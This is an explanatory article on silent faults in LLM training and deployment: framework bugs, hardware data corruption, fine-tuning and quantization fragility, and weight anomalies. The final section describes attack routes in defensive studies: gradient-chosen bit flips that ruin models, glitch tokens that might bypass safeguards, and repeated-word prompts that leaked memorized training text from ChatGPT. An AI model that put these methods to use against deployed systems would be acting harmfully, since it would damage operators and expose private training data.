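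The loss probably stayed normal because the divided network still worked. Each GPU normalized its inputs with its own copy of each normalization layer, then passed them to its own slices of the large matrices, which could adapt to that copy. The loss was correct for this divided network, but a released model has only one copy of each layer, and nobody was measuring the loss of that version.

Jiang and colleagues report in their slides that it took ten days to notice the fault and four more to diagnose and fix it. In their paper, they count nine days after detection for merging the copies and limiting the damage. The developers found the fault while investigating another problem, before anyone had deployed or fine-tuned the model. In late March, they discussed thomasw21's *Sync layer norm* (2022), a draft workaround that used the average of the copies in every forward pass. The first version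 had a bug that replaced the stored weights with the sum of all the copies in each forward pass. A later update made DeepSpeed clip the gradients on every GPU in the group.

Merging the copies exposes the damage, because matrix slices that adapted to different copies then have to share one. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by training a small transformer with the same bug on program code. After 2,000 steps, merging raised the validation loss by 1.1% and the test loss by 2.7%. After 4,000 steps, the increases had grown to 3.1% and 4.7%, but two checkpoints of a small model are not enough to estimate how much merging would have raised BLOOM's loss at the end of its run.

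### Learning the rules from correct runs

Comparing the copies during training would have revealed the fault almost immediately, since any difference between them is an error. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which they presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2025, to find and check such rules automatically. It works in four steps:

1. It runs example programs that are known to train correctly, and records their function calls and the state of the model and optimizer. For each array of weights, it stores a hash, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change.
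2. It proposes rules from five templates. One template requires two values to be equal, and another requires certain functions to run in a fixed order.
3. It tests each proposed rule against the records and looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it drops the rule.
4. It checks the remaining rules while a new model trains.

The third step matters for rules that rarely hold. In the example records for BLOOM's training code, the rule that two weight arrays are equal failed 38 times for every time it held, so a filter based on frequency would have discarded it. TrainCheck kept the rule but limited it to arrays that have the same name and that each GPU holds in full. It needed only a two-GPU run to find this condition.

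Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, which they reproduced from bug reports, forums and social media. It detected 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. The BLOOM bug first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third. Monitoring the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two of the 20, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. An existing tool that checks array shapes caught one more.

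TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 errors, missing one that ended training too early and another that corrupted only the saved checkpoint. Its detection rate also depends on the example programs it learns from, averaging 82% with two programs similar to the faulty one and 76% with five randomly chosen tutorials. Jiang and colleagues chose errors with known causes, so the 18 out of 20 result may not carry over to unexplained faults.

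On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six programs, and below 5% when it had learned from two or three. A single run can still produce many false alarms. In one faulty program, 52 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were real. Many of the rest concerned a function the model did not use, so they were easy to dismiss. Checking 100 rules slowed training by at most 2% in five of nine programs, but by 40% and 63% in two very small ones.

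TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs. *TTrace* (2025) presents another checker, for training spread over many processors. It detected all 11 known silent bugs in its test and three new ones. In some of these bugs, the code skipped the step that adds up partial results from different processors, so each processor continued with only its own part of the sum.

### Processors that return wrong numbers

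Hardware and its drivers caused 12% of the 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, compared with 32% each for users' code and training frameworks. The hardware fault that is hardest to detect is silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory can repair small errors in stored data, but it cannot detect a mistake in a calculation. A defective chip may fail only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so it can pass its tests and fail months later.

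Silent data corruption is common in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption.

Earlier research had mostly simulated these faults. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at once, with code that always performed the operations in the same order. All healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. They compared each pair in three ways:

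1. After every attention or feed-forward computation, they compared the results and gave the faulty machine the correct values before it continued. Twelve machines made errors in this test. On the worst one, an average of 2.9% of the values in attention's forward pass were wrong. Several machines at times returned values that were off by more than 100 times their correct size.
2. After every training step, they reset the faulty machine's weights to the correct ones. The error in the gradient was never larger than 5.1% of the gradient's norm.
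3. They let the errors accumulate. The training loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, while the weights drifted steadily away.

One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to diverge. The drift grew at a similar rate on most machines, although their error frequencies in the first test differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only trigger the divergence and that the shape of the loss surface largely sets its speed. This agrees with the experiment in which Liu and colleagues slightly perturbed a model's weights. The distance between two sets of weights can therefore show that something went wrong but is a poor measure of how faulty the machine is.

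### What happened in fine-tuning

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, the model trained on a healthy machine answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, and most of the models trained on faulty machines scored within about one percentage point of that. These models answered at most about 6% of the questions differently from the healthy machine's model, which is less than the 6.7% that changed when the training data was reordered on a healthy machine.

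However, the loss spiked on three machines during fine-tuning on CosmosQA. It recovered on two of them, but on machine 6 the spike came near the end, and the finished model answered none of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options would get about 25% right, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers. The same machine produced a normal model on other tasks.

A machine's error rate did not predict the damage. In the first test, machine 6 returned about two wrong values per billion in attention's forward pass. Nearly 3% of the values machine 11 returned there were wrong, but its CosmosQA model still scored 90.6%. The true error rates may have been higher, because pausing to compare results reduces the load on the processors, which reduces errors. Machine 14 rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared every computation, but its gradients were wrong at every step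 when they compared results only once per step.

Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty machine. In a large run, one faulty machine would do only a small part of the work, so the other machines' correct results would usually dilute its errors. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in pretraining, but their runs were much shorter and smaller than those of leading models.

### Why comparing copies can miss corruption

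Comparing weights across replicas would have caught BLOOM's fault, but it does not catch every hardware error. Large runs keep several replicas of the model, give each a different part of the batch, and average their gradients before updating the weights. Suppose four replicas should each compute a gradient of 1, but one returns 5. The average is then 2, and all four replicas make the same wrong update. Their weights remain identical, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

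A reliable check has to repeat the calculation before the replicas average their gradients. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step and compares the gradients. They also tested checksums, which add extra rows and columns to a matrix multiplication to reveal errors, but these did not reliably detect the corruption.

Recomputing every step would double the computation, so other researchers have looked for signs that a particular step needs it. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications in about one in ten training steps. The inputs were BF16 numbers, which have one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Flipping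 the last fraction bit of 1 changes it to about 1.008, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

In a model with 60 million parameters, every run with injected faults ended with different weights from the fault-free run, but in most of them the evaluation loss stayed close to normal. Nearly all of the measurable increases in loss came from faults in the backward pass, some of which raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Clipping limits the norm of such a gradient, but it also shrinks the correct entries to almost nothing, so the corrupted entries determine the step.

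Faults in the forward pass were mostly harmless, although some pushed the largest attention logit into the thousands or far beyond. Attention logits normally change smoothly between training steps, so Altenbernd and colleagues treat a sudden jump as a strong sign of corruption. When their detector flagged a suspicious update, they recomputed the latest step, which worked in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained on a single GPU at a much higher fault rate than real machines have, so the results show which faults are dangerous but not how often they occur.

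Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that faults in computing the queries and keys during the forward pass caused persistent deviations in training. Their protection recomputes this part and adds other safeguards, which increases running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Both studies found that the attention scores are sensitive to faults, but their findings differ on whether training soon recovers from an error there.

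### Exact rules and learned quantities

Some parts of training have only one correct result, so checking them requires no threshold. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation system that Amazon uses to run such checks. For example, the system fills every weight with an invalid number before loading a checkpoint, so any weight that the loading code skips is easy to find. To test how a framework exports a model, it trains for one step at a learning rate of zero and checks that the exported weights match the originals bit for bit. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in three training frameworks and five recent models.

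Other parts of training have a correct result only up to rounding. To check the gradient g of a group of layers, the system compares it with a gradient g₀ from a separate FP32 calculation:

- s = ‖g − g₀‖/‖g₀‖

It reports a fault if s is more than four times the larger of two noise levels: the difference between two identical runs, and the difference between BF16 and FP32 in the reference code. If these are 0.5% and 1%, the limit is 4%. The gradient errors of 14 of Ma and colleagues' 15 faulty machines would have stayed below that limit, but an exact comparison with a healthy machine exposed them.

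Two copies of a weight must be equal, but no rule determines how large a learned quantity, such as an attention logit or a spectral norm, should be. Logits large enough to be clipped in Kimi K2 were normal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TrainCheck cannot check the size of such values because it stores hashes, which show whether two arrays are equal but not how large their entries are. It also cannot inspect code written in lower-level languages, such as FlashAttention, so it would miss rounding errors like those Chen, Dong and colleagues found there.

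## Damage that appears only in fine-tuning or compression

Either a defective processor or a weakness in the base model (the model that pretraining produces) can ruin a fine-tuning run. Two base models with the same loss can lose very different amounts of ability when developers fine-tune them or store their weights with fewer bits.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Pretraining on more text normally improves a base model, but it can make the model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect, which it calls catastrophic overtraining. The researchers took checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on the same conversations, using the learning rate that gave the best instruction following. The base model kept improving until the end of its 3 trillion tokens.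 After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was no better than the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

The effect is small and does not always occur. It was absent in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to interpret images, longer pretraining kept improving its image scores, although some of its language scores fell.

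Later OLMo-1B checkpoints had trained on more text and at lower learning rates, because the rate fell during the run. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run.

They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights and measured how much the perplexity on web text rose. The more text a model had trained on, the larger the rise. Suppose a model's perplexity falls from 30 to 25 to 23 as training continues, while the noise adds 1, then 3, then 8. The noisy model's perplexity falls from 31 to 28, then climbs back to 31. With stronger noise, this climb starts earlier in training.

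Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower rate limits the damage but also what the model learns. Even with the best rate for each new task, perplexity eventually got worse with longer pretraining, on web text for four of six tasks and on the task itself for two.

### Why overtraining can happen in a simple network

Springer and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a linear network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the singular values of its target one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Each value it learns lowers the loss, but also gives noise in the weights something more to distort. If the noise has standard deviation γ, then in the ideal case, learning one more singular value σ changes the expected loss of the noisy network by:

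- σ(2dγ² − σ)

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. Learning a singular value of 5 lowers the noisy network's loss by 15, but learning a singular value of 1 raises it by 1. Late in training, only small singular values remain to be learned, so further training eventually raises the noisy network's loss.

The proof for fine-tuning assumes that the new task has the same singular vectors as the old one but larger singular values. Fine-tuning then overwrites the values the network has learned. Learning a value σ lowers the original loss by σ², and replacing it with σ′ adds (σ′ − σ)², so the increase exceeds the earlier reduction once σ′ is more than twice σ. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained values delays this point but makes the network do worse on the new task. Language models are not linear and their tasks are not related this simply, so the proof shows how overtraining can arise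 but cannot be used to predict when it will.

### Training length or a falling learning rate

Later studies put more of the blame on the learning rate. As the account of loss spikes explained, plain gradient descent is stable only where the curvature of the loss is below 2/η. In many networks, training pushes the curvature up toward this limit, so lowering the learning rate η allows it to rise further. At the end of pretraining, the gradient is small, and a change Δ in the weights raises the pretraining loss by about:

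- ½κ‖Δ‖²

Here κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. If κ doubles, the same change does twice the damage.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated the sharpness (curvature) of the loss at checkpoints of five public models by measuring how much adding noise to the weights changed the models' predictions. Two of these models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, trained at a constant learning rate and lowered it only near the end. Their sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. SmolLM3 also began losing much more general ability in fine-tuning at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

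In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining models with a constant learning rate and with several falling schedules, then finding the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table compares the constant-rate model with the best falling-rate model on each measure, with benchmark differences in points.

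| Model | Base validation loss | Base benchmarks | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

In all three cases, the constant rate gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned one. The gains are small, but the usual practice of choosing a schedule by its effect on the base model would have missed them.

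The learning rate probably explains only part of the effect. When Springer and colleagues trained small models, the rate fell to zero in every run, but sensitivity still grew with the amount of training text. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, in OLMo and in an older type of language model.

### Training for a flatter loss

If sharpness makes a model fragile, an optimizer that reduces sharpness should make it more robust. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

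Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on program code. When the models had learned the code equally well, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for AdamW and 0.1 for SAM. SAM also did better among models with equal pretraining loss before fine-tuning, so that loss alone doesn't predict how much damage fine-tuning will do. Higher peak learning rates also reduced the damage, even when they made the base model worse.

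SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so Watts and colleagues used it only for a final 50 billion tokens of training in a larger test on OLMo-2-1B. The resulting model scored 42.9 on the base benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for the standard recipe. But it lost 22% to 35% less performance when fine-tuned on three datasets, and 40% less when stored in 4 bits. For a fourth dataset, on music, Watts and colleagues report an improvement in one passage of their paper and none in another.

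The damage also depends on how developers fine-tune. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the damage in OLMo-1B by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or by mixing pretraining text into the new data throughout. Rofin and colleagues found that among models fine-tuned to the same training loss, those that used lower learning rates kept more of their general ability. A fragile base model can therefore still do well if developers fine-tune it gently enough.

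### How one outlier erases ordinary values

Quantization rounds a model's numbers. A common 8-bit format stores whole numbers from −127 to 127. To use it, the code divides the largest absolute value in a row by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every value to the nearest multiple of that step. The table shows how rounding changes four ordinary values as the largest value in their row grows.

| Largest value in row | Step size | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
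|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0063 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 0.94 | −0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 600 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an outlier of 60, quantization badly distorts the values 0.8 and 0.3 and rounds 0.1 to zero. With an outlier of 600, it rounds all four values to zero. The outlier causes no such loss before quantization, because a floating-point format adjusts its precision to each number separately.

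Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in language models in *LLM.int8()*. Using one scale per matrix raised the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 13.30 to 14.59, and that of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08. The larger model therefore lost its advantage over the smaller one when compressed. Giving each row and column its own scale still left the larger model's perplexity at 16.48.

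The cause was a few outlier features. A text of 2,048 tokens could contain 150,000 outlier values, but in models with up to 13 billion parameters, they occupied at most seven coordinates. Dettmers and colleagues therefore computed every coordinate containing a value of 6 or more in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits. Over 99.9% of the values still used 8 bits, and perplexity returned to 12.45. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero instead raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%.

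### Current methods for 4-bit models

Four-bit formats have at most 16 levels, so outliers do even more harm. *OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates outliers as LLM.int8() did, with a 16-bit path for the outlier coordinates alongside a 4-bit path for the rest. Where outliers do not stay in fixed coordinates, it uses 8 bits instead. Average accuracy fell by 2.19 points in Qwen3-8B and 1.12 points in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

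Other methods rotate the activations and apply the reverse rotation to the next weight matrix, which preserves the network's function but spreads each outlier over many coordinates. An outlier of 600 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates adds only about 9.4 to each. *OffQ* (2026) reports that rotated activations still vary too much for reliable 4-bit use, so it converts the outliers into offsets that a 4-bit format can absorb, with each offset shared by a group of values. *MosaicQuant* (2026) handles outliers in the weights by adding a second set of 4-bit numbers for the few blocks that need correction, which keeps accuracy close to that of 16-bit weights.

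These methods matter because the range of activations varies widely between models. Chen, Tian and colleagues surveyed 24 checkpoints of open models and found that the largest activation was in the residual stream in 22 of them. In two pairs of Qwen models with similar total size, the mixture-of-experts version had a smaller peak activation than the ordinary version, by a factor of 14 in one pair and 23 in the other. Instruction tuning lowered the peak of Qwen2.5-32B from 30,848 to 22,144 but hardly changed it in two smaller models.

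They also applied simple 8-bit quantization to the layer with the largest activation in each of eight models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose peak activation is low, the power of the rounding error was about 1/800 of the original signal's. In most models with medium or high peaks, it was between 1/25 and 1/10. Capping the largest 0.1% of values in those models made the error almost as large as the signal, presumably because these values contain most of the signal's power. But two other Qwen3.5 models with low peaks had much larger errors than Qwen3.5-0.8B, so a low peak does not guarantee a small error.

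### When outliers fail to predict the damage

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found an even weaker connection between the size of outliers and accuracy after rounding. They trained models with up to six optimizers, stopped each model at the same validation loss, and rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy after rounding was 62.5% with AdamW, 63.9% with the optimizer Shampoo and 47.8% with Muon. Yet outliers, relative to the median, were smallest in the Muon models and largest in the Shampoo models.

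An outlier measurement describes the rounding error in one place, but later layers can amplify or reduce that error. If each of 24 layers enlarged the incoming error by 10%, the error would be almost ten times as large at the end. Vlassis and colleagues therefore compared the activations h of each original model with the activations h′ of its quantized version:

- R = ‖h′ − h‖²/‖h‖²

At the end of the network, R correlated strongly with accuracy after quantization, while the outlier measurements showed little or no correlation. The experiment used simple rounding without rotations or separate treatment of outliers, so better quantization methods might change the ranking of the optimizers.

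### Quantization damage during training

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured the damage from quantization in hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They rounded only the weights, to 3 and 4 bits, using GPTQ, and measured damage as the relative increase in validation loss. In SmolLM3, the damage rose early in training and then stayed fairly constant for trillions of tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, validation loss improved but the damage rose sharply.

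To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of training text, researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and copied it at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. They then finished training each copy while lowering the learning rate. All the copies ended with similar damage, despite large differences in training length.

This result challenges the conclusion of Kumar and colleagues in 2024 that quantization does more harm as models train on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that pattern with a learning rate that fell gradually throughout each run. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. But Watts and colleagues saw more damage after training on many tokens in 60-million-parameter AdamW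 models, even when the rate fell only in the last 10% of training, so the amount of text may still matter in models this small.

Developers can choose training settings that reduce the damage from quantization. Where two learning rates gave similar validation loss, the higher one gave a better 4-bit model. Averaging checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate also helped. At full precision, the averaged model had a higher loss than models that finished training with a falling learning rate, but at 3 bits it had a lower loss than any of them.

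Vlassis and colleagues found that higher learning rates produced larger activation outliers, but in these GPTQ experiments higher learning rates led to less quantization damage. Both findings can hold because GPTQ leaves the activations at full precision. Large activations therefore do not enlarge any quantization scale, and the damage depends on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. Rounding the activations as well adds a separate source of error.

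### Pretraining without outliers

Some developers prevent activation outliers from forming. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues changed softmax so that attention heads could switch off without producing outliers. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) presents an improved version that also works for models that predict the next token.

Park and colleagues (2025) took this further with outlier-safe pretraining. They used it to train the 1.4-billion-parameter model described earlier, which still performed well in 4 bits. That model had trained on a trillion tokens, so long training does not inevitably make a model fragile. The method uses Muon, but Muon alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, since Vlassis and colleagues found that their Muon models lost far more accuracy than their AdamW models.

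### Which measurements gave warning

Base loss and benchmark scores did not reveal fragility, and the model with the better scores was sometimes the more fragile one. Sensitivity to weight noise is the most promising warning sign for fine-tuning. Developers can measure it on the base model before they know the new task, and it rose along with later damage in several independent studies. Yano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.71 between average curvature and the score after fine-tuning, but across only seven versions of one model. These studies compare checkpoints or closely related runs and do not establish a level of sensitivity at which an unfamiliar model would fail.

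Weight size can also distort the measurement. Halving the weights before a normalization layer leaves the outputs the same but makes the curvature four times as large, so noise of a fixed size does more harm. A lower learning rate lets these weights shrink, which may account for part of the rise in sharpness. Repeating the tests with noise scaled to each matrix's norm would help separate the effect of weight size from other causes of the rise.

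Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning is more closely tied to the damage. Watts and colleagues found that SAM lowered this curvature, and that the formula ½κ‖Δ‖² usually gave a rough upper limit on the rise in loss. But the formula requires Δ, which they knew only after fine-tuning, so it can help explain the damage but not predict it.

For compression, the largest activation is a rough warning sign for problems with simple 8-bit scaling, but outlier size failed to predict 4-bit accuracy across optimizers. The error R predicted it much better. Measuring R requires quantizing the model, but this is a small drawback because developers can quantize and test a copy of a checkpoint. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues recommend that developers do this while choosing training settings, when they can still change the learning rate.

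## Whether weight anomalies make a model exploitable

A weakness in a model is exploitable if someone can use it to cause a failure or a hidden behavior on demand. Some of these weaknesses arise by accident in ordinary training, and others are planted by an attacker. An accidental weakness can leave an obvious mark in the weights or activations, which is useful if it points to the weakness before anyone sees the failure, but an attacker can try to plant a weakness without leaving a mark.

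### Super weights

Setting a single weight of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, to zero stops the model from writing coherent text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that this change cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. When they removed the other 7,000 largest weights, some of them larger than this one, accuracy fell only to 69.2%. They call such a weight a super weight and found between one and six in each model they list.

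Super weights help create massive activations. In the earlier SwiGLU notation, a super weight is one of the large weights dᵢ that connect a product to an output coordinate. The one in LLaMA2-7B writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shrank its massive activation by 75%. Manually restoring the activation recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

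Super weights can be located from a model's activations. If a feed-forward output matrix has one very large input x and one very large output y for the same token, the weight w connecting them is probably large too, because y is then roughly wx. Yu and colleagues needed only one short text to find these spikes. The super weights stayed in the same positions after instruction fine-tuning in the models they checked.

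The size of a weight is a much poorer guide. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the published super weights from five models, which all collapsed. In five other models, removing the two largest weights in the feed-forward output matrices had almost no effect. The largest weights in one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were larger than those in OLMo-1B, one of the models that collapsed. They conclude that not every model depends on super weights. But they did not search the second five models for activation spikes, so those models may have super weights elsewhere.

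Multiple-choice benchmarks can understate the damage because a model that can no longer write may still rank the right answer above the wrong ones. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

Activation spikes can also be false alarms. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports spikes in every mixture-of-experts model tested, but removing the suspected weights broke only Qwen3-MoE. Some spikes appeared with one particular prompt and disappeared when activations were averaged over 100 varied prompts. The three true super weights were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical.

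So an activation anomaly can narrow the search for this weakness in advance to a short list of candidate weights, which developers can test by removing each one from a copy of the model. Developers may also get some warning from the weights alone. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports that a singular direction calculated for each layer predicts where token vectors suddenly become very long.

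### Single-bit faults in stored weights

Anyone who can rewrite a model's weights freely can ruin it without knowing about super weights. These weak points matter more when a fault changes only a tiny part of the weights, such as a single bit in memory. Radiation or unstable voltage can flip bits at random, and attackers can flip chosen bits in some memory chips.

If a computer stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, flipping the lowest bit of 5 changes it to 4, while flipping the highest bit changes it to −123. When a weight multiplies an activation x, an error of Δw in the weight changes the output by xΔw, so the same flip does more damage where the activation is an outlier.

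In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small open model with 8-bit weights, flipping an average of three in every 10,000 bits in each trial. Perplexity passed 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. They traced some of the failed trials to flips that could each ruin the model alone. These flips were all in weights that multiply the same input channel. That channel's activations reached about 6, while those of the surrounding channels were mostly within 0.2 of zero.

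Their defense, RoR, uses the same kind of rotation as the 4-bit methods described earlier. It spreads each activation outlier over many channels, so no single weight multiplies a huge number. RoR measures the largest activation in each channel on ordinary text and mixes the channels with the largest values most thoroughly. A defender can therefore use the activation anomaly to decide where to act before any bit has flipped.

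At the same flip rate, bit flips ruined an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B in 34 of 1,000 trials but never ruined the version protected by RoR. RoR also had no failures in three other models, but this is weaker evidence because their unprotected versions failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials. Liu and Chen then used gradients to choose the most harmful bits to flip. Perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips in all eight unprotected models. With RoR, six of the eight stayed below 100 for all 100 flips, and the other two lasted 79 and 99 flips.

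Most of the benefit seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, an existing rotation method for quantization, also had no failures under random flips and did as well as RoR against chosen flips in five of the eight models. RoR did better in the three smallest. Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the main weight matrices, so embeddings, normalization factors and quantization scales could still be weak points.

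*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates damage after it has occurred by comparing the faulty model's activations with those of a clean copy. If no clean copy exists, it scales each layer's contribution up and down and flags the layer whose scaling changes the loss most. This can guide a repair, but it doesn't identify dangerous bits in advance.

### Rarely trained tokens

An attacker can exploit some weaknesses just by sending the model text, without access to its memory. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training, often from a different and smaller collection of text, so it can include strings that rarely appear in the training text, such as fragments of forum usernames. These strings are known as glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or unrelated output. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp."

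*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find such tokens from the embeddings. A token's input vector gets no gradient unless the token appears in the text. If it never does, weight decay shrinks the vector toward zero, or the vector stays at its small initial value. Output vectors get gradients even for unused tokens, because every prediction involves the whole vocabulary. The gradient for token i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h (see the section on output logits). For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every plain gradient step pushes its output vector away from the current h. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, so their output vectors end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

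Land and Bartolo therefore ranked tokens by the length of their input vectors or, in models that use the same matrix for input and output, by the angle between each vector and the average vector of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the models to repeat the top 2% of candidates and confirmed a token if its probability always stayed below 1%. A test of the whole vocabulary of the open model OLMo 7B confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%. Of the accidental weaknesses, this is the clearest case where a weight anomaly could be used to locate the problem in advance.

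The results also support the explanation. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, had 200 confirmed tokens, compared with 49 to 67 in two versions of GPT-2. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built its vocabulary from the text they trained it on, had only 10.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 still have glitch tokens. It counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. On average, 14.9% of the vocabulary met this definition in the ten models tested. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 17.2%, or 22,026 tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B. Most of that difference probably comes from the definition, since a model can miscount the letters in a word it otherwise handles well.

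Glitch token failures can look like ordinary mistakes. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. Their repair replaces each known glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and broke none of the normal ones. The repair relies on tests of the model's behavior, not on its weights.

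*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) offers another score based only on weights, which picked out a glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B. The token was already well known, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score would find new ones.

It is less clear how much an attacker gains from glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo, citing earlier work, warn that these tokens might help people bypass a model's safeguards, but their tests measured only whether models could reproduce the tokens.

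### Repeated words and attention sinks

A language model asked to repeat one word many times may drift into unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes produced memorized training text this way. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the drift to the mechanism behind attention sinks.

A text's first token can attend only to itself, which helps later layers recognize it and give it a massive activation. Repeating one word many times can have a similar effect. An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. If a text has 10 opening tokens followed by 990 copies of a word, and all receive equal attention, the copies supply 99% of the average. The output is then almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues proved that the two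 outputs converge as the number of copies grows.

In LLaMA-2, the neurons that normally produce the massive activation at the first token also responded to the repeated words. Disabling these sink neurons shortened the vectors of both the first token and the repeated words, which is good evidence that the same mechanism is responsible for both. Yona and colleagues then held a sink neuron at its ordinary value for every token after the first. In their examples, this stopped the drift, and scores on five benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of three models.

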